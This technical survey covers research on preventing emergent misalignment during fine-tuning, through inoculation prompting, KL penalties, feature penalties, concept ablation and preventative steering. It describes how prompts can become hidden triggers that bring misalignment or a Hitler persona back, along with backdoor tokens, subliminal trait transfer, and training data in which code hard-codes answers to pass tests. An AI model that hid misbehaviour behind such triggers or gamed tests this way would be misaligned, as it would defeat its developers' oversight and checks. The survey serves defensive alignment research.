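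This account predicts that a prompt with no relevant meaning should inoculate once the model has learned to expect the trait after it. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it further on German answers only. When these answers followed a neutral system prompt, the model began answering in German as Bob too. When they followed "You are Alice", it still answered in Spanish as Bob. The Alice prompt gave no such protection without the first stage of training. In another version, where Alice wrote in capitals, the Alice prompt worked less well than a direct instruction to capitalise, so a learned association is not always strong enough.

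A more puzzling result comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference from seemingly unrelated data. GPT-4.1 was told to love owls and wrote about 30,000 lists of numbers. A copy fine-tuned on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Training with a prompt about loving owls blocked the increase, and so did a prompt about hating owls, but a prompt about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the lists had taught the model to favour the word "owl" rather than to like the animal. The best inoculation prompt may therefore not accurately describe the trait the developer sees.

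### Choosing a prompt

The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), worked partly at Anthropic and took the method's name from Tan. *Inoculation Prompting* applies the method to four datasets that teach something useful along with something unwanted. It also examines whether a developer could pick a good prompt before training by checking how strongly each candidate brings out the unwanted trait in the original model. The last column of the table gives the correlation between that strength and the prompt's success as an inoculation.

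| Training data | Desired trait | Undesired trait | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python solutions that pass only the visible test | Correct programs | Hard-coded answers | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Restaurant reviews in which a mention of ambience always goes with a high score | Judging the reviewer's opinion | Scoring by ambience | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Divisor problems in which the user's proposed answer is always right | Solving the problem | Confirming wrong answers | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
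| Replies on Reddit that are both persuasive and toxic | Persuasion | Toxicity | Qwen2-7B base | 0.69 |

Inoculation reduced the undesired trait in all four settings when the researchers chose a suitable prompt. In one setting, they trained Qwen2-7B base on Python solutions that were all hacks. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, presumably because the hacks had taught it how to follow a request and lay out Python code. The simpler remedy of adding a safety instruction only at test time worked less well than inoculation in this setting.

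A correlation of 0.57 means the strength of a prompt accounts for about a third of the variation in its success (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The calculation also included neutral and unrelated prompts, which neither bring out the trait nor inoculate against it, so some of the correlation comes from the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts. In the divisor problems, every prompt that failed to bring out sycophancy also failed as an inoculation, but three that brought out a lot of it were not much help as inoculations. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, and replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. A developer can use the check to rule out prompts that won't work, but still has to train with the rest to find out which ones do.

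Qwen2-7B base is an exception. None of the prompts made it hack before training, probably because it had never learned to follow instructions, yet several inoculated it well. Low initial error cannot explain this result, because hacking was not already likely at the start. The model may have learned early in training to connect the instruction with hacking, leaving little error to drive a more general change.

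Wichers and colleagues found few side effects from inoculating against a trait that was absent from the data, although training on clean Reddit replies with the prompt made a model worse at following instructions. In preliminary tests on the coding and Reddit data, longer training weakened the protection. The researchers suggest that training can override the model's original understanding of the prompt.

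### A fixed prompt affects both traits

When a model is trained with a fixed prompt, a trait it learns can become tied to that prompt, even if the prompt has nothing to do with the trait. Riché and Warncke call this conditionalisation. To see how much of inoculation's benefit comes from it, they repeated seven set-ups from the two original papers and added irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus.

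The two-weight model used for the insecure-code mixtures, *f* = *b* + *cz*, shows how this could work if *z* is now 1 when the prompt contains the added sentence and 0 otherwise. Every training prompt contains the sentence, so training changes both weights equally, as it did for insecure code alone. If the sentence is irrelevant, each weight ends at 0.5, and half of every trait depends on the sentence. But the original model already follows an instruction to speak Spanish. Suppose *c* starts at 0.9 for Spanish. Training then adds only the remaining 0.1, split equally between the weights, so *b* rises by 0.05.

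The table gives the strength of each trait when the added sentence is absent.

| Training on capitalised Spanish | Capitals | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 1 | 1 |
| One irrelevant sentence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One instruction to speak Spanish | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 versions of that instruction | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| The instruction on these examples, plus capitalised English without it | 1 | 0 |

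With 1,000 versions, each has its own *c*, which only a thousandth of the examples can change, while every example changes *b*. Nearly all the remaining error therefore goes into *b*. This restores the capitals and doubles what is left of the Spanish. (A real model would recognise that the versions mean the same thing, so the change would be smaller.)

Riché and Warncke saw roughly this pattern when they taught a Qwen model to answer in French, the desired trait, using data that was also playful. A fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both traits. Replacing it with thousands of rephrasings restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness. Rephrasing usually gave worse results than this. With insecure code and reward-hacking data, it removed most or all of the protection against emergent misalignment.

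Some of Riché and Warncke's results do not fit the simple account. In the Spanish and capitals experiment, irrelevant prompts did not suppress the traits and even seemed to help them spread. Each condition had only one training run. In most of the tests in the two original papers, prompts unrelated to the trait did much worse than inoculation prompts, which is further evidence that the content of the prompt matters. Riché and Warncke accept that inoculation has a real effect when it works well, but conclude that conditionalisation accounts for part of the reported benefit, though they cannot say how much.

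They also warn about prompts that ask for everything the training data teach. If a model already writes insecure code when instructed to, it has almost nothing to learn from training examples that include that instruction, so any lack of misalignment afterwards would come from a lack of training.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

If an inoculation prompt makes the undesired trait depend on the prompt, adding the prompt at test time should bring the trait back. Tan and colleagues found this with insecure code. They also got misaligned answers with the system prompt "You write secure code", which is the opposite of what the model had learned to do.

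Dubiński and colleagues tested this more widely. They trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code, using the prompt about malice as the inoculation, and then asked them the usual eight questions under various system prompts. Harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" produced misaligned answers in these models but not in the original GPT-4.1 or a model trained on secure code, so the misalignment came from the inoculated models' training. It reached 31% across tests that included the original inoculation prompt.

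Training on the 90 harmless facts that match Hitler's biography gave a more extreme result. The researchers mixed the facts with 3,000 ordinary examples and trained ten models under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". As in the earlier experiment, the facts had a distinctive format, and the models behaved normally unless a question used it. When one did, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation suppressed this in nine of the ten models when the system prompt was absent. When the inoculation prompt was restored, those nine claimed to be Hitler almost every time, far more often than models trained without inoculation.

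Similar prompts could also bring back the Hitler persona. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so in up to 90% of answers from some of the models and in none from others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" had a substantial effect, so a developer who added it as a precaution would have made the persona more likely to appear. But when the inoculation prompt instead mentioned a well-known 20th-century person, only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

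The educational version of the insecure-code data, in which users give a legitimate reason for wanting flawed code, has much the same effect. GPT-4.1 trained on it looked almost entirely aligned on ordinary questions. When Dubiński and colleagues added a note about preparing class materials to those questions, an average of 7.1% of the answers were misaligned across seven models. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the effect is not general. Tan and colleagues had already found some misalignment in educational models told that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class, and they regard the educational requests as a kind of inoculation. This supports the referee's suspicion that the educational control had merely tied the behaviour to a cue.

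### Using the model's own answers

In these experiments other sources wrote the answers, so even a good inoculation prompt left much for the model to learn. If the model itself writes the answers under the inoculation prompt, the prompt should already account for most of what they contain. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuning it on those answers with the same instruction in place. To leave the model something to learn, they removed every answer containing a word that began with "a". They also fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers written by Qwen3-32B.

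When given the exact training prompt, the model trained on its own answers (on-policy data) was misaligned 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the model trained on Qwen's answers. Similar and opposite prompts had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 a lot, but not Qwen3-32B.

Reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its final answer, also helped. They may contain an innocent explanation, such as the user asking for a wrong answer as part of a game. Under the training prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on answers that Qwen wrote without reasoning, and 3.1% of the time after training on answers that included the reasoning. The rate was 6.3% when Qwen had reasoned but the researchers deleted the reasoning before training. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other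 than the text of the traces, perhaps the empty markers left in the answers or a difference in the answers themselves.

These results may help explain why Anthropic reported a 75–90% reduction in misalignment from inoculation in reinforcement learning, where models train on their own reasoning and answers. However, Anthropic measured that reduction without the training prompt, so it does not show how the models would behave with the prompt.

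### Inoculating only the bad examples

Dymkiewicz and colleagues attribute both the loss of the desired trait and the unwanted triggers to putting the inoculation prompt on every example, which leaves no examples of how the model should behave without it. The obvious remedy is selective inoculation, which puts the prompt only on examples that contain the undesired trait. Tan and colleagues had already used it on a dataset of half Spanish and half French answers. After ordinary training, the model spoke Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When only the Spanish examples carried the instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model reliably spoke French.

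It also works when clean examples are scarce. In five set-ups, Dymkiewicz and colleagues used data in which 95% of the examples showed both traits and 5% showed only the desired one. Giving the clean examples a neutral prompt instead of the inoculation prompt substantially increased the desired trait in ordinary use. It reduced leakage only modestly, because with one neutral prompt the model saw only one kind of situation in which the undesired trait should be absent.

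Their own method, stratified inoculation, adds more varied prompts to the clean examples and shows those examples more often. The prompts are of four kinds: neutral ones, unrelated facts, requests for the opposite trait, and explicit instructions to disregard the inoculation prompt. The last two are meant to stop similar-sounding prompts from becoming triggers. Of the 5,000 slots in the training data, 3,750 hold mixed examples with the inoculation prompt and 1,250 hold clean ones. The clean slots are filled from 250 different examples, each used about five times.

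On average, this reduced leakage to the level of a model trained only on clean data and preserved more of the desired trait than ordinary inoculation. Repeating the clean examples mainly reduced leakage, while preserving the desired trait depended more on having many different clean examples. In the two set-ups with harmful advice, emergent misalignment was lower than with ordinary inoculation, though in one of them it stayed clearly above its original level.

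The method requires a developer to know which examples are clean. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues put flawed examples among the clean ones, the undesired trait returned under ordinary prompts. But inoculating clean examples did almost no harm, so developers should use the inoculation prompt for any example they are unsure about.

All these versions require the developer to know the undesired trait, although a rough description is sometimes enough. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 insecure programs whose requests contained a trigger and 6,000 secure ones whose requests did not. They largely prevented the trigger from working by adding the same prompt to every example, describing a malicious assistant that misbehaves only when it sees "an unusual token". A developer could write this prompt without knowing the token or which examples were bad, but would have to suspect that there was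 a trigger, since a prompt that mentioned only malice was much less effective.

### Removed or made conditional

Whether inoculation removes a trait or only makes it conditional depends partly on what the original model could do. GPT-4.1 could already speak Spanish on request before fine-tuning. If an inoculated model speaks Spanish when told to and English otherwise, it has not picked up a Spanish habit that needs removing. Wichers and colleagues explain the method this way, saying that the instruction removes the pressure to internalise the behaviour. On this reading, the model that speaks Spanish when told to is just following instructions, as it could before training.

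Some of their tests are consistent with this. They gave the inoculation prompt, or a similar request for the undesired trait, to models trained with and without inoculation. In four of six models, inoculation did not make the trait more common on request, and it made the model trained on Reddit replies less toxic when asked to be mean. But the models trained without inoculation had also learned the undesired trait, so equal rates show only that inoculation did not add to what ordinary training teaches. Inoculation made the other two models more likely to show the trait when asked, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B base, also became more willing to follow harmful requests in general.

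The evidence that training creates new conditions is stronger. Obedience cannot explain why a request for truthfulness makes a model misaligned, or why a prompt forbidding unexpected characters makes a model answer as Hitler. The original GPT-4.1 also did not become misaligned under the harmless prompts. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Bejjani on risky financial advice, in which the prompts that inoculated best were also the strongest triggers afterwards, with an almost perfect correlation. The two-weight model predicts this, because a large *c* keeps *b* small during training and also brings the trait back when the prompt returns.

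In supervised fine-tuning, inoculation usually makes the trait conditional, and how narrow the condition is depends on the prompt and the data. Stratified inoculation makes it narrower but deliberately leaves the exact prompt as a trigger. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened that trigger by pairing the prompt with some clean answers. They also tried adding a password to the prompt in the flawed examples, and a wrong password or none in the clean ones, so that a developer could block the correct password once the model is deployed. The undesired trait then appeared mostly with the correct password, but in some set-ups the password alone brought out part of it.

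## Penalties for moving away from the original model

To write an inoculation prompt, the garden centre's owner has to describe what is wrong with the letters. If he doesn't know, but was happy with how the model behaved before fine-tuning, he can train on the letters and add a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the original model's. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) calls this kind of penalty the most straightforward defence against losing safety during fine-tuning.

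The usual cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained model gives reply *y* to prompt *x* with probability *p*(*y* | *x*), and the original model gives it with probability *q*(*y* | *x*), then

*D*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) log [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *q*(*y* | *x*)]

The sum runs over all possible replies. Training then minimises

loss on the letters + β × average of *D*(*x*) over a chosen set of prompts

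where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a customer says something false, and the original model agrees 10% of the time and corrects the customer 90% of the time. If training raises agreement to 20%, *D* is 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.9), or about 0.04. At 50% agreement it is 0.51, and at 90% it is 1.76. Small changes therefore cost almost nothing, and large ones cost a lot.

The developer runs both models on the same stored text and compares their probabilities for each next token. With a LoRA adapter, this takes little extra memory because switching the adapter off restores the original model.

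### The choice of prompts

*D*(*x*) measures change only on the prompts that the developer picks, and this choice matters a lot. Suppose each trait has a strength *f* = *b* + *cz*, as in the model of the insecure-code mixtures, where *z* is 1 for prompts like those in the letters and 0 otherwise. The original model shows neither trait. The letters contain both Latin names and agreement, so each trait has a target strength of 1. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so the penalty here is ½*f*².

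| Prompts used for the penalty | Latin names, prompts like the letters | Latin names, elsewhere | Agreement, prompts like the letters | Agreement, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The letters' own prompts | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A broad mixture of other prompts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other prompts with a mistaken claim but no plant or animal | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

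A penalty on the letters' own prompts halves both traits, much as the equal penalty on both weights did in the two-feature example. A penalty on a broad mixture of other prompts keeps both traits from spreading. That is useful when the trained behaviour should stay in one context, as when Zhao and colleagues confined goblins to one system prompt. Here, however, the owner wants Latin names to spread.

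Only the last choice separates the traits. A prompt such as "Lyon is the capital of France, isn't it?" lets the model agree wrongly but contains nothing to name in Latin. To choose such prompts, the owner must already suspect that the model agrees too much. The model will still agree with customers who write in about pruning, because training on the letters rewards that and the penalty doesn't cover it.

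A penalty on the training prompts might still be a good general precaution if change on those prompts reliably accompanied unwanted change elsewhere. The evidence on this is mixed. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets of its old tasks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an *R*² of 0.96 for this relation and calls it surprising, because the measurement doesn't use the old tasks' prompts. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 (an *R*² of about 0.27) across its models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Both results concern lost skills, and new bad habits may behave differently.

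### A small set of good examples

Azarbal and colleagues compared ways to prevent unwanted generalisation when a developer has only a few examples of good behaviour. In one setting, they trained Gemma-2b-it on the divisor problems that made it more sycophantic. In the other, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, aiming for a model that gave bad advice about medicine but behaved well on every other subject.

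The set of good examples was limited to less than a quarter of the size of the training data and did not cover all the situations where the unwanted behaviour appeared. For the medical setting, it contained about 300 helpful, honest and harmless conversations. For the divisor problems, it contained replies that corrected users' false claims about capital cities.

The seven methods differed in how they used these examples. The simplest added them to the training data, with ordinary or extra weight. Another computed a KL penalty on them, and a third penalised changes in the model's internal state at every layer when processing them. Direct preference optimisation trained the model to make the good answers more likely relative to worse ones. O-LoRA trained one adapter on the task and another on the good examples, and penalised overlap between the two. SafeLoRA adjusted the task adapter using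 the difference between the model's weights before and after its assistant training.

The remaining method, gradient projection, changes each update directly. If *g*ₜ is the gradient from the task and *g*ₐ the gradient from the good examples, the update uses

*g*ₜ − [(*g*ₜ · *g*ₐ) / (*g*ₐ · *g*ₐ)] *g*ₐ

This vector has zero dot product with *g*ₐ, so by the first-order formula a small step along it leaves the loss on the good examples unchanged. The step may still change the loss on prompts whose gradients point in other directions.

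For each method, the researchers plotted task performance against good behaviour elsewhere, varying the method's strength where possible. They found a consistent trade-off. The KL penalty gave a better trade-off than the more sophisticated methods, and training for longer with the penalty improved it further. Results varied little from run to run in the medical setting, but the confidence intervals were wide in the divisor setting. SafeLoRA did badly in the divisor setting, and the researchers suspect that assistant training had made the model more sycophantic, so that the difference in weights was a poor guide to removing sycophancy.

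### Why adding the examples failed

When Azarbal and colleagues simply added the good examples to the training data, the model learned to imitate them but behaved little better elsewhere. Weighting these examples heavily enough to prevent the misalignment made the model worse at the task and at related skills.

They reproduced this failure in a toy experiment. They taught Gemma-2-2b-it a rule for colouring points until it was 100% accurate on new points and words. Each prompt included a trigger word from one of seven categories. They then fine-tuned the model to swap the colours only when the trigger word was about positive emotions. It swapped them for every category, so its accuracy on the other six fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category corrected its answers for that word but for hardly any others. Adding examples with five words from a single category also raised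 accuracy in other categories. A few varied examples can therefore change how a model generalises, while examples that repeat one word may teach it only an exception.

The kind of example also mattered in the realistic settings. A more diverse safety dataset worked better than the 300 conversations. In the divisor problems, the model stopped confirming wrong divisors only when the examples corrected wrong divisors, not when they corrected mistakes about more distant subjects.

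It is less obvious why a KL penalty on the same examples did so much better than imitating them. One reason may be that imitation uses only the tokens in the stored answer, whereas the penalty compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so each prompt provides much more information about how the original model behaves. The stored answers also came from another source, so imitating them meant learning their style, and some were only the better of two poor answers.

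### Penalties on the training data itself

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. Their four criteria were that a method should prevent broad misalignment, let the model learn the narrow behaviour in the data, let it learn harmless tasks, and keep its answers coherent.

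The study first compared four methods and later added inoculation prompting. The first was a KL penalty computed on the customer's training data, so it needed no additional examples. The second, LDIFS, penalised changes in the model's internal state on the same data. The third added an activation direction for "evil" during training, and the fourth mixed in ordinary, harmless conversations. The training data were insecure code or subtly bad advice on law, medicine or security.

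The table shows the results of using the KL penalty on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Broad" is the percentage of answers to general questions that were misaligned, and "narrow" is the same percentage for questions on the subject of the training data. Each row is based on one run per dataset.

| Strength β | Code, broad | Code, narrow | Medicine, broad | Medicine, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 51.6 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
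| 0.01 | 1.1 | 52.5 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 50.2 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 25.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

A weak penalty removed most of the broad misalignment from the code model and almost none of the narrow behaviour. In the medical model, the same penalty removed only half of the broad misalignment, and a penalty strong enough to remove most of it also removed almost a third of the narrow behaviour. The strongest penalties left little of either. At 0.1, the penalty setting chosen for the main comparison, broad misalignment fell by 90–92% on all four datasets, while the models kept 38–69% of the narrow behaviour.

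Under the two-weight model, both kinds of misalignment should fall in proportion, but the broad kind fell much faster. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which counts an answer as misaligned only if it scores below 30 out of 100. If answers to general questions started closer to that threshold, a small improvement would lift more of them above it.

A developer could also vary the penalty's strength over time. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a KL penalty that decays during training. In the two-weight model, a penalty on the training prompts that decays to zero only delays the result that training would reach without it, so any lasting benefit would have to come from something that model leaves out.

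LDIFS had almost no effect on misalignment. Mixing in harmless conversations worked much better, even though these amounted to only 5% of the training set, or about 270 examples. Kaczér and colleagues improved on random selection by choosing conversations whose answers were much less probable under misaligned models than under the original model. An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the original model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores (1.5 − 1.0)/1.0 = 0.5. They added the highest-scoring answers to the training data, filtering out refusals to avoid selecting too many. The selected conversations reduced broad misalignment by 94% on average and left at least 95% of the narrow behaviour in place, so the researchers rated this method best overall.

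Azarbal and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding about as many good examples was not enough, but they used a stricter standard. They counted any answer scoring below 80 as misaligned, because the original Qwen3-8B never scored lower. Kaczér and colleagues would count an answer that scores 50 as a success. The conversations were also different, and the toy experiment suggests that variety helps.

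The source of the answers probably matters less. When Kaczér and colleagues replaced the answers in the randomly chosen conversations with ones the original model wrote, broad misalignment stayed about the same. But incoherent answers became much rarer in a 32-billion-parameter model.

Mixtures could also cause the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found. The misalignment rates here are averages over eight questions in three formats each, so a low average could hide a higher rate in one format.

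### The cost to harmless tasks

A KL penalty discourages any change from the original model, including changes nobody would object to. To test this, Kaczér and colleagues wrote algebra problems that redefine the operators. In one version, + means multiply and × means add, so 4 + 2 is 8. Ordinary fine-tuning brought accuracy on three such versions to 30–38%. With the KL penalty at 0.1, it stayed between 0% and 1%. None of the other methods prevented the model from learning these problems.

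The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from zero to 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 44.6% with the penalty. The penalty's effect may depend on how improbable the right answers were under the original model.

Suppose the original model gives a required token a probability of *q*, and treat all other tokens as one alternative. With β = 0.1, the combined loss −log *p* + 0.1*D* is lowest at *p* = 0.97 if *q* is one in a thousand, but at *p* = 0.69 if *q* is one in a million. An answer with ten such tokens would then be right 73% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second. A model that has read a lot of arithmetic is presumably very sure that 4 + 2 is 6, but may only be unsure about Faroese, so the penalty would probably hinder training it to give a different sum more than training it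 to write Faroese.

In reinforcement learning, stronger penalties reduced performance more. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 66% of school maths problems before training and 91% after it. With KL penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, it solved 88%, 78% and 61%, so the strongest penalty left it slightly worse than before training.

### Penalising one kind of change

If a general penalty has too many drawbacks, a developer who knows the undesired trait can penalise only movement towards that trait. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tested this on subliminal learning. A model with a malicious system prompt wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on them gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time.

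The researchers measured the trait using the probabilities that the model gives to a fixed set of answers. Their penalty is zero while this measure stays within a narrow band around its original value, and grows with the square of the distance outside it. With this penalty, misaligned answers fell to 6.4%, with no loss of accuracy on the number task. A KL penalty strong enough to match this reduction lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. However, the targeted penalty lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by about 4 points when the hidden trait was a liking for an animal.

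In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) applied a similar idea to emergent misalignment. They trained a Llama model on bad financial advice and compared its internal features with those of the original. From the features that had changed most, they selected 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They then trained the original model again, adding a penalty whenever one of these features moved from its original value in the harmful direction.

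The same 20 features worked for bad advice on other subjects and for vulnerable code. Averaged over six domains, the penalty at one strength reduced broad misalignment by 93% and the narrow behaviour by 4%, and raised the rate of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points. This was a better trade-off than with a KL penalty. But a developer has to produce the misaligned model once to find the features.

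Misalignment also gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one pass through the data, even under strong penalties. It disappeared again when they replaced the trained model's internal state at the penalised layer with the original model's state as the trained model wrote each token, so the harmful signal was still passing through that layer in a form the 20 features did not capture. Finding and penalising more features kept misalignment lower. Training on the bad advice still favours the broad change, so if a penalty covers only some of the routes to that change, training still pushes the model towards it through the others.

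A developer might also limit a change without describing the trait, by restricting what the model learns through the tokens that every conversation shares. The goblin habit that spread widely in Zhao and colleagues' experiment depended mainly on such tokens, so this restriction could plausibly keep a habit from spreading to unrelated prompts. In the two-weight model, it would be a penalty on *b*, the part of a trait that appears under every prompt, so it would limit the Latin names as well as the agreement.

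### When a penalty separates two traits

These penalties have worked most clearly when the trained behaviour was supposed to stay on one subject, such as bad medical advice. Limiting all generalisation is enough in those cases, but not when the model also has to generalise a desired trait, as in Riché and colleagues' comparison.

A penalty can work better if the developer computes it on prompts where the undesired trait would appear and the desired one would not. Such prompts are hard to find, as the divisor experiment shows. Corrections about capital cities contain no arithmetic, so a penalty on them should let the model improve at maths, but these corrections did not stop it from confirming wrong divisors. Examples about divisors did stop it, but they also involve the skill the model was supposed to learn. A penalty on one measured trait or a few features avoids this conflict because it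 leaves other changes unpenalised, provided the developer has identified the trait and training does not produce it in another way.

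## French answers with dangerous advice: removing or supplying the unwanted trait inside the network

A penalty discourages an unwanted change but doesn't prevent it. A developer can also edit the network's internal state during training and stop editing afterwards. One kind of edit removes the representation of the undesired trait. The opposite kind supplies the trait artificially, leaving the model little to learn about it from the training data. The garden centre's owner could use either to keep his assistant from becoming agreeable, provided he knows that agreeableness is the problem.

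### Deleting a concept during training

As a language model processes a token, each layer reads and updates a long list of numbers, its internal state *h*. An activation direction *v* is a list of the same length, scaled so that *v* · *v* = 1. The dot product *v* · *h* measures how strongly the concept is present. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). It removes the concept with a projection:

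*h* ← *h* − (*v* · *h*) *v*

For example, if *h* = (2, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), then *v* · *h* is 2 and the new state is (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this state with *v* is zero. To remove several directions at once, the developer makes them perpendicular, puts them in the columns of a matrix *Q*, and replaces *h* with *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*.

To find the directions, the developer fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and compares its internal states with the original model's on the same text. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the few directions along which the differences vary most. Alternatively, a sparse autoencoder can supply the candidate directions. A person or another language model reads the passages where each candidate is most active and selects those that represent something unwanted. The developer then fine-tunes the original model again with the projection applied at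 a few layers, and removes it after training.

The researchers tried this on three tasks. The first was writing insecure code, where the selected directions were active on text about crime, violence or secrets. CAFT reduced misaligned answers about tenfold on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and sixfold on a Mistral model, and both still wrote insecure code. In the second task, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, which in every training example also matched a gender stereotype about a profession. In the third, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions, and the model had to learn to ignore one.

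In the last two tasks, the right rule and the wrong rule gave the same answer throughout training but opposite answers in the test. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning usually answered the test wrongly, and CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. It failed on a pair of questions about subject–verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers could not isolate directions for two closely related concepts.

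The multiple-choice results are better evidence of selective generalisation than the insecure-code result, because the desired rule had to work on new questions, whereas the desired trait in the code task was narrow. However, CAFT does seem to do more than limit learning, since its models were much less misaligned than models trained on fewer examples that wrote insecure code equally often. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) recommends stopping training just before misalignment appears, by which point models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. It acknowledges that CAFT gives a better trade-off, but notes that CAFT requires someone to study each model's internals.

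Removing a single direction may be enough to reduce the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) took the difference between a model's average internal state on misaligned and on aligned answers, and projected it out while training a LoRA adapter on insecure code. Afterwards, 2.0% of the model's coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they projected out a random direction. The model kept most of the narrow habit, since 8.0% of its programs were insecure, compared with 10.4% with the random direction. They ran the training only once per condition.

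When Nadaf projected out a persona during training on bad advice, the narrow habit disappeared too. Insecure code may be easier to separate from a persona, because a model can write a flawed program without taking on a malicious character.

### Adding a concept during training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering in 2025. It adds the unwanted direction to the internal state throughout fine-tuning:

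*h* ← *h* + α*v*

where α sets the dose. To find *v*, the developer has the original model answer the same questions under system prompts that ask for the trait and under others that ask for its opposite. The direction is the difference between the average internal states on the two sets of answers. When training ends, the developer sets α to zero.

Chen and Arditi later recommended the method because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that MMLU scores hardly changed, but they found that the method only partly suppressed unwanted traits. They fine-tuned three models on data showing either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). Ordinary fine-tuning raised these traits to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering they tried (α = 3), sycophancy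 ranged from 28% to 76% and hallucination from 70% to 95%.

Steering also changed how the models responded to harmful requests. With the hallucination direction, the share of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. Training on the hallucination data had apparently weakened the model's refusals, and steering may have prevented much of that damage. With the sycophancy direction, the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. An activation direction for one trait can therefore affect others, even when exam scores stay the same. Each figure comes from a single run, and because the data did not teach a separate desired trait, the experiment can't show whether steering preserves one.

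### Why opposite edits can have the same effect

In the first-order formula, the size of a weight's update depends on the product of the remaining error and the weight's effect on the output. Supplying the trait makes the error small. Projecting out the trait's direction leaves the error but stops anything written along that direction from affecting the output. In either case the product is small, so training hardly changes the weights that would produce the trait through that direction.

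The two edits have different effects when the network has another way to produce the trait. Suppose the trait's strength is *w*₁ + ½*w*₂, where *w*₁ acts through the direction the developer has found and *w*₂ through one the developer has missed. Both weights start at zero, and the target strength in the training data is 1. The table gives the strength that remains after the developer stops editing, for squared loss and a learning rate of 0.1.

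| Edit during training | After 20 steps | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 1 |
| Project out the known direction | 0.40 | 1 |
| Add 0.9 of the trait | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Subtract 1 from the trait | 1.86 | 2 |

Projection slows the learning of the trait, but the error remains and eventually drives *w*₂ all the way up. Misalignment returned in a similar way when Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised a limited set of features and kept training. Adding most of the trait leaves little error for either weight to remove, so it does not matter that the developer missed a direction. But if both traits help to predict the same words, it can also reduce learning of the desired trait, as the frozen 0.9 did in the two-feature example.

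Subtracting the trait during training, as in the last row, strengthens it. Training makes up for the amount subtracted, and the excess remains when the subtraction stops. Drake and Eberstadt observed this in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice. Steering it away from its misaligned persona during training raised broad misalignment from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three runs. Steering along random directions gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%.

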